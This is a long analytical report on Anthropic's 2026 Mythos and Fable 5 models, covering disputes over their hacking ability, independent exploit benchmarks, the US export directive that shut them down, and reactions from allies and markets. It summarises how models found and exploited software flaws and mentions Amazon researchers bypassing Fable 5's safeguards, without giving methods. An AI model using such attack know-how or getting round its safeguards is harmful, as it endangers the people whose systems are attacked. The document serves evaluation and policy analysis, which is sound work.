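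The open weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits, were due about eleven weeks after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic could therefore have waited until early August and still released its guarded model first, though its lead would have been only a few weeks instead of the months it had expected.

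## The view that the danger was exaggerated

People who wanted Anthropic to wait thought Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, and so did many who wanted it released. Other critics thought Anthropic had overstated the danger in April. They didn't consider the May plan reckless, because they believed the model had never been very dangerous, and they thought the plan showed that the restriction had been marketing.

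This view combines two claims, that the model was less exceptional than Anthropic said and that the warnings served the company's business. Either can be true without the other. Hörndlein, replying to the May plan, suspected Anthropic of building anticipation but still expected Mythos to be very good at finding flaws.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

In an April interview with the podcaster Ashlee Vance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Claude Mythos. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called the restricted launch "clearly incredible marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping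 AI in the hands of a small group.

Contrary to the joke, Anthropic was giving Glasswing's partners up to that amount in free credits, though these can also win customers. OpenAI was restricting its own models too. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that only vetted defenders could get versions with fewer guardrails. So OpenAI also thought these abilities needed safeguards, but it was willing to sell a guarded version to everyone sooner than Anthropic was.

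Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, objected that Anthropic's evidence was vague. Her objection was hard to answer in April, because most of the flaws were still secret and the hashes Anthropic had published could prove that a report existed but not that it was correct.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June by contrasting Anthropic's warning about the technology with its decision to sell it. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class, and it sold Fable 5 with safeguards against the use it had warned about, so the sale doesn't necessarily mean that it never believed the warning.

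None of these three objections involves testing the model, but several other people ran tests. Their results for finding flaws differ from their results for building attacks.

### Small models recognised some of the same flaws

Within two days of the launch, AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tried Anthropic's showcase examples on much cheaper models. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, described the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

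The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common in servers and network equipment. The code copies data sent by a stranger into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits. An attacker can send too much, overwrite the neighbouring memory and take complete control of the machine. Fort gave eight models only the function (block of code) that contains the mistake, told them it handles data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, a small fraction of what leading models use, and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

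A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system known for its security, was much harder to detect. Finding it requires recognizing that a comparison between two numbers gives the wrong result when they are very far apart. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, but its output described the OpenBSD code as "robust".

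Fort concluded that the system around a model, which chooses what code to examine and checks the answers, matters more than the model. AISLE offers its customers such a system. He acknowledged the limits of the test, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly outstandingly capable but that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive its abilities were.

Others drew stronger conclusions from the test. The Decoder ran the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although its article notes that AISLE and a second company, Vidoc Security, did not dispute the model's overall performance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, pointed out that Fort had not shown that anyone could give a cheap model a large codebase, ask for security problems and get the same flaws.

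### Why finding a flaw is harder than recognising it

Someone who gives a model the faulty function has already done most of the search. A large project can have hundreds of thousands of files, and a single file can have thousands of lines, many of which look slightly suspicious. A model that reads the whole file has to decide which suspicious lines to pursue. It has far fewer wrong answers to choose from if it is shown only the faulty function and asked to check its security.

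In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, reported on 17 April that it had given Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eight attempts each at the FreeBSD flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 attempts when they saw the whole file, and recognised the problem in all 24 when they saw only that function, though Gemini's answers were less precise. Opus 4.6 did mention the right function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, but only after reporting a different bug.

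The whole-file version is the fairer comparison because Anthropic also had Mythos Preview work through projects file by file. Semgrep also tested two open-weight models. Given the whole OpenBSD file, the five models together named the right function as their main finding in only 1 of 40 attempts.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, May 2026) tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos, or that public records strongly suggested it had found. Each model was given the file or files containing a flaw and tools for searching the code, but no description of the problem. Each made three attempts at each flaw, and 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the successes and a Claude model for one. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, had none.

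Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort showed it the function. But when David and Gervais gave it the two relevant files, almost 3,000 lines in total, it missed the flaw all three times and reported other problems in the same code. This was the most common kind of failure among the three models, which submitted 53 candidate flaws, most of them plausible but different from the ones the researchers were looking for.

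The study is less favourable to Anthropic than it may seem, because David and Gervais did not test Mythos Preview and chose six flaws it was already known to have found. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts Mythos needed to find them. A different model might do badly on these six and well on others that Mythos missed. Some of the 53 candidates may also have been real flaws, and three attempts are too few to measure a low success rate. The Claude result needs particular caution because the paper calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

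Fort had anticipated the objection about singled-out code. A company can write software that splits a project into functions and shows each one to a cheap model, so that "a thousand adequate detectives" search everywhere. This could work, but the models also have to recognise safe code. If a project has 10,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, it will report the flaw along with about 500 false alarms.

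A reader raised this problem with Fort, who then tested six models on the patched FreeBSD function. In 12 of 18 attempts, the models still reported a vulnerability. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the flawed and the fixed code. A recently patched function is probably harder to recognize as safe than an ordinary one, so the error rate across a whole project should be lower. Still, checking reports was already the bottleneck for open-source maintainers in May, and a tool that produced mostly false alarms would have made it worse.

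### Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is uncertain

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from curl, a library that programs use to transfer data over the internet. It is among the world's most thoroughly checked software, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Project Glasswing. Epoch AI noted in its June review that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, who doesn't sell a competing model, saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more or deeper problems than earlier tools.

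Curl is an extreme case because earlier tools had left little to find. AISLE's record suggests that a good system built on other models could also compete with Mythos on software it had searched. In a later post, AISLE wrote that it and Anthropic were each credited with three publicly listed FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. That is a small sample chosen by a company with a stake in the comparison, and both companies may have found others that are not yet public.

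But Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws than usual. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it had not found any new kinds of flaw.

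A partner with a new model and free credits would probably have found more flaws even if the model were no better than the last one, because it searched more. Earlier Claude models could also find flaws in Firefox. David and Gervais noted that Firefox 148 already contained fixes for some that Anthropic attributed to Opus 4.6. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the first Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms that could not get Claude, and found that the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The comparison makes a general rise in flaw-hunting a less likely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the model's quality from that of the money and effort that came with the programme.

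Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearer advantages were raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, partly because it can often build a working attack that proves a suspected flaw is real. This reduces the checking humans have to do, but it is a smaller advance than the "leap" Anthropic announced in April.

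If the critics are right, organisations outside Project Glasswing could in April have found many of the flaws in their software with models already on sale, provided they had the staff to run the search and check the results.

### Building attacks was where the model stood out

AISLE's test barely measured the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post of 22 May, that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. In March, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

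Fort asked his models how they would attack FreeBSD. A full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 separate messages. None of Fort's models proposed this. Several proposed other methods that looked plausible, but Fort did not test them, and he accepted that this kind of invention set a Mythos-class model apart.

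AISI, a UK government institute, then tested more directly how well the model could attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

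The simulated network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A headline claiming that AI can break into any company would go well beyond this result, though many hospitals, schools and small firms do have weak defences.

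Exploit-building tests are more informative for comparison with other models. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses the 41 Chrome flaws on which the British and US institutes later tested Kimi K3. A model gets each flaw with its patch and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 attack goals it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code.

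The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of ExploitBench. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI switched off the safeguards around these models, so the scores compare what they can do rather than how often they refuse.

The scores understate the practical difference, because a model gets credit for partial progress that an attacker could not use. In the earlier tests that Cheng and colleagues reported, Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard tools, though one did it twice with special tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models in those tests, but the benchmark's creators checked the results, and CAISI's separate run also put Mythos Preview well ahead.

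A second academic benchmark, *ExploitGym*, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. Cheng and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6, released in February, exploited 15. Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, but only about 30% more than GPT-5.5.

The results for the two rival models look like this:

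| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of attack goals reached | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| ExploitGym, working exploits for 898 flaws | 157 | 120 |
| AISI's 32-step attack, attempts completed | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| CTF-Archive, share of hacking puzzles solved | 65.6% | 70.5% |

The third row is for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first evaluated. GPT-5.5 does better in the last row, which comes from CAISI's report, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

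Many people in May thought the two models were equal, a conclusion that could reasonably be drawn from puzzles like those in the last row alone. Epoch AI gave two reasons for the confusion. Some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received, and several tests had become too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI's longest exercises show the second problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, although each exercise would take an expert at least eight hours.

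Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. On this evidence, the first claim is wrong about building attacks, although other developers could close a lead of that size within a year. By August, UK AISI / CAISI wrote that completing the 32-step attack was no longer limited to a few models. Four publicly released closed models had done it, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done it once in ten attempts.

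ExploitBench is also directly relevant to the fear of a wide release. It gives each model a known flaw and its patch, so the test resembles what criminals do when they attack people who haven't installed an update. Mythos Preview therefore led in a skill that would make slow patching more dangerous.

### A commercial motive does not make a warning false

Anthropic was raising money and preparing to list its shares, so it benefited if investors and customers thought its technology was ahead of everyone else's. A restricted model also gets attention, and the company chose which large companies could try it first.

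Critics who said Anthropic exaggerated its lead over other companies were right. Axios reported that at the April launch Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. But 23 days after the launch, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack and had done better than Mythos on some of the shorter exercises. Although GPT-5.5 was still behind at building exploits, Anthropic's lead was much less clear than it had told the public to expect.

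The warning would have suited Anthropic's business whether or not it was true, so the company's motive doesn't show that it invented the danger. The motive is a reason to discount claims that nobody else can check. Such claims were a serious problem in the first days after the launch, but a much smaller one once AISI, CAISI and academic researchers had run their own tests. The critics had commercial interests too. Altman sells a rival model, and AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools that would look less useful if one restricted model could do everything.

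Some of Anthropic's choices are also hard to explain as marketing alone. It let a government institute test the model and publish the results, which could have embarrassed the company. For nine weeks it didn't sell its best model to most of its customers, while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. When it released Fable 5, it blocked many security requests from paying customers. If Anthropic had thought the model's hacking ability was ordinary, it would have had little reason to annoy them.

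## How political leaders and regulators responded

Governments had been preparing for Mythos for seven weeks when Anthropic announced on 28 May that it would release Mythos-class models to all customers. Few leaders or regulators seem to have responded to the plan itself. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic US senator, did so within a week, but most official statements are about the April launch or the public release on 9 June. The strongest response came on 12 June, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

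### The April warning to banks

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in the week of Mythos Preview's April launch to warn them of the model's cyber risks, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026). Several large US banks then began testing the model at the two officials' urging.

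Other financial authorities held similar meetings. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April. The next day, participants at a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to form a working group on the threat.

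These meetings were about preparing banks for attacks. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, both praised Anthropic for limiting access to the model. The restriction also left European banks without the model, and the French company Mistral AI began developing its own in response.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said a wider release depended on progress on safeguards, while Hassett's condition was that the government should be ready. The two conditions came into conflict in June.

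### The White House wanted access for itself

Around 1 May the press reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the administration was concerned that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model.

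Only the first concern is a reason to think the model is too dangerous to share, since the second is about who gets to use a scarce product. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was already using Mythos Preview.

The NSA was using Mythos despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. By late April the White House was working on a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models anyway. It was therefore trying to expand the government's access to Mythos while opposing wider access for companies.

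Anthropic still expanded the programme on 2 June, adding roughly 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had objected to.

### From compulsory vetting to a voluntary review

On his first day in office, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety. By early May 2026, his staff were discussing whether the government should check new models before companies released them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, drawing on the New York Times, reported that the options included a formal government review. Some officials preferred a weaker system that would give the government first access but no power to block a release.

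On 6 May Hassett described the stronger version in Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), saying that future models which might create vulnerabilities should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA, the US drug regulator, must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May and that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former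 "AI czar", raised concerns.

Trump signed an order twelve days later, and accounts differ on how much had changed. BGR called it scaled back. The newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, thought officials had almost certainly removed a process for vetting models. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, and Lennett described them the same way. A direct comparison with the draft is better evidence than a comparison with press descriptions of it.

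The review period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying reduced it to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This substantial change may have come before the leaked draft, or it may be one of the few differences between that draft and the final version.

### What the order of 2 June said

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals first with defence, giving agencies 30 days to strengthen the protection of government systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Critics of Project Glasswing had worried about organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.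 Under the order, the Department of Homeland Security was to help these organisations get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

The order then turns to new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified. By the same date, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

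- ask the government whether a model it was developing qualified
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that would get early access

In the text, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners. News reports often described them as a review before public release, which would come later. For Mythos Preview, the equivalent period would have been the month before Project Glasswing began.

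The order also stated that nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This was the opposite of Hassett's drug-approval approach. But the sentence limited only the powers the section created, so it did not prevent the government from requiring a licence under another law.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. If it had submitted the models for review on 2 June and allowed the full 30 days, even its trusted partners would have had to wait until 2 July. The release did not breach the order, because the review was voluntary, 30 days was the maximum, and agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and others in the weeks before the launch.

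### A senator's reply to the May plan

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on 3 June. The subtitle of the committee's press release, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026), refers to Anthropic preparing to release "Mythos-class AI models", so the letter was a direct response to the 28 May plan.

In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Warren asked Bessent what the Treasury was doing to protect the financial sector from attacks that use AI. She warned that weak security could expose customers' financial data and destabilise the financial system. Bessent had given bank chiefs a similar warning in April. The press release blamed the administration's deregulation for leaving the financial system exposed.

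### Mark Warner's remark about classified systems

On 11 June, two days after Fable 5 came out, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into" nearly every classified US system in hours rather than weeks. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Rudd did not make the claim at the hearing. The witnesses listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a trade association and three research organisations. The public therefore had a senator's summary of what a general had said. A screenshot that soon spread online left out that attribution and said the NSA had confirmed the break-in. The personal website Virtual Uncle pointed out that no agency had confirmed it.

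On 23 June a US official gave a more cautious account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together through Project Glasswing. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

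The official was anonymous, so this account is also hard to check. But it is more specific than Warner's, and "broke into" is a natural way to misdescribe a test that found flaws. Neither account gives the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the access the model had at the start. The result is good evidence that Mythos could help defenders of sensitive networks, but poor evidence that an outsider could use it to break into them. It is even weaker evidence that an outsider could do so with Fable 5, which had safeguards against such work.

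In the longer version of the quotation that Virtual Uncle gives, Warner was thankful that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing alone when a "less ethical CEO" might be in charge. People took a different argument from the shorter version.

### The directive of 12 June

The administration stopped relying on voluntary measures the next day. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials referred Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the danger to the global financial system (Fortune, 2026). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

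Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The requirement therefore covered allied governments, foreign engineers at American companies and many of Anthropic's employees.

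Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), other experts doubted that the law applied. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy, and the export rules do not control remote access.

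The order took a form the department sometimes uses, a private letter telling a single exporter that it needs a licence. These letters usually cover dealings with particular foreign parties. Just Security, a legal website, noted that applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a more specific worry, that a group linked to China had already gained access. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned this or which group was involved. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised the matter with it.

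An administration official gave Axios another reason for keeping the models locked down, which was that the government first had to harden its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is the argument for giving defenders a head start, applied to the government itself. It fits the order of 2 June, which gave agencies until 2 July to strengthen protection of those systems.

The official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed Mythos's capabilities. Most of the exploit-building tests support the claim that Mythos was ahead. But they do not show why a lead of a few months over GPT-5.5 justified banning Mythos worldwide while leaving GPT-5.5 unrestricted, particularly as Jassy had said he was worried about both companies' products.

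Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. Sacks, who had helped keep the 2 June order voluntary, defended the directive on X the day after Lutnick issued it. He wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

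Anthropic and people close to it disputed much of this. The two sides' accounts, as they appeared in Fox Business, Reuters and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), compare as follows:

| | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic knew this would be the first test of the new order | The government knew the date, did not object, and approved the release |
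| The calls on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | Officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| Fixing the bypass | Amodei refused | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
| Seriousness | A threat to national security | A narrow bypass, of little use to attackers |

Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a reason to defend their own side. The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes without explaining the danger, Anthropic could regard a request for details as reasonable while the officials took it as a refusal. The claim that the government approved the release would matter most if true, but it comes from one person close to the company, and another said only that the government had not objected.

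### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic had no quick way to identify foreign nationals. So it suspended access for everyone, as the lawyer Forrest (2026) explained in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. Even an American company with a single account might have foreign engineers using it, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. on 12 June.

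Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It wrote that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial model that had reached hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted this done through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, neither of which the directive had provided.

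That is a reasonable objection, but Anthropic had helped create the alarm. In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti argued that the company would have to take some responsibility for any overreaction, because it had lobbied harder than anyone for governments to take AI's dangers seriously. Officials who had heard since April that a model of this class could threaten national security were unlikely to treat a reported bypass as routine.

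Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. In the spring, the White House had tried to protect the agency's use of the model by keeping other customers out.

### Customers and the security industry

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed the open letter led by Stamos, according to Reuters, and later reports put the number above 100. The signatories, including people at Adobe, Nvidia and Google, asked Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban, which they thought mainly hurt defenders.

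In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said that defenders were running out of time before attackers made full use of such models, and that the directive left them even less. She also warned that a ban on foreign staff would split security teams and slow patching. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email-security company Sublime Security, did not think access to Mythos needed restricting yet, but thought more capable models might one day justify it.

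People disagreed about how the episode would affect voluntary review. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would cooperate with government testing if it could lead to a shutdown based on results the developer considered inaccurate. Someone familiar with the directive told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now be careful not to antagonize the White House.

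The second prediction was more accurate, at least in the short run. Two weeks later, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI expected to release the model more widely in the following weeks.

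### Allies wanted to be on the inside

European politicians mostly responded to the loss of access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the directive took it away within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the directive a "wake-up call".

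British politicians took a similar view. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, and he saw this as part of a longer decline in technological leadership. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of building its own competitive AI. Lagarde had taken nearly the opposite position in April when she praised restraint, but she was responding to a company's decision to limit its model, while Tugendhat was responding to a foreign government's power to withdraw one.

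The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Évian, France, that same week, and Amodei attended a working lunch with them on 17 June. According to Chatham House, there were attempts around the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most capable models. This would have let more governments in without a general release. Chatham House warned that countries outside the scheme would fear falling behind in cybersecurity.

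Chatham House also thought that excluding allies weakened safety, because foreign AI safety institutes could no longer test the models and share what they found. This was a real loss, since AISI had produced some of the best public evidence about Mythos Preview.

The US government also faced a commercial cost, because it had a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the administration's willingness to end all foreign use of the best models so abruptly showed that the strategy behind the programme was no longer relevant to decision-makers. A foreign company choosing an AI supplier now had to consider whether Washington might cut off its access overnight.

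### How the restrictions ended

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American according to Chatham House. Fable 5, the safer public version, stayed offline for a few more days. This order makes sense if officials cared more about who used the technology than about what each version refused to do.

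On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the directive altogether, citing the Commerce Department's evaluation of the risk that the models "now" presented of reaching the wrong users. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day with stricter safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The stricter safeguards are one obvious possibility. Lutnick did not publicly attribute the reversal to progress in hardening the government's systems, the condition an official had given Axios on 12 June.

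Lutnick also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the order of 2 June, issued less than a month earlier, had ruled out creating a compulsory approval process. A month before the voluntary framework was due, Anthropic promised to give the government access to future models and their safeguards before release.

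## How financial markets responded

When Reuters reported the plan on 28 May, Kachwala described Mythos as "market-moving" without saying which markets it had moved. The phrase probably refers to falls in software and security shares on 27 March, after the leak, and on 9 April, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. No similar fall followed the plan. Security shares rose on 28 and 29 May, but so did most software shares, and market reports mainly credited strong results from the data company Snowflake and the computer maker Dell.

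### Share prices from the leak to the release

Three security companies appear most often in the coverage. CrowdStrike's software watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack, Palo Alto Networks protects company networks, and Zscaler screens the traffic between employees and the internet services they use. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Project Glasswing.

| Date | Event | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | Software shares |
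|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Leak | −6% | −5% | −6% | – |
| 7 April | Launch of Mythos Preview | about $427 the next day, up 11% since 30 March | – | – | – |
| 9 April | Software sell-off | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% | S&P 500 software index −3.1% in the morning |
| 27 May | Zscaler's forecast, Google's new product | −3.4% | −3% | −31% | – |
| 28 May | Anthropic's plan, Snowflake's results | +4.2% | at least +3% | – | Software fund +2.6% at midday |
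| 29 May | Day after the plan, Dell's results | +8.3% | +8.3% | – | Software fund +5% |
| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 | – | – | – | Workday and Oracle −3.1%, Palantir −3.2% |

A dash means the market reports for that day give no figure. The companies' moves on 9 April are closing figures from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, and CrowdStrike's price on 8 April is calculated from them. Several other figures were recorded before the market closed. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported the falls of Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler on the morning of 27 March, and the figures for 9 June are from that afternoon.

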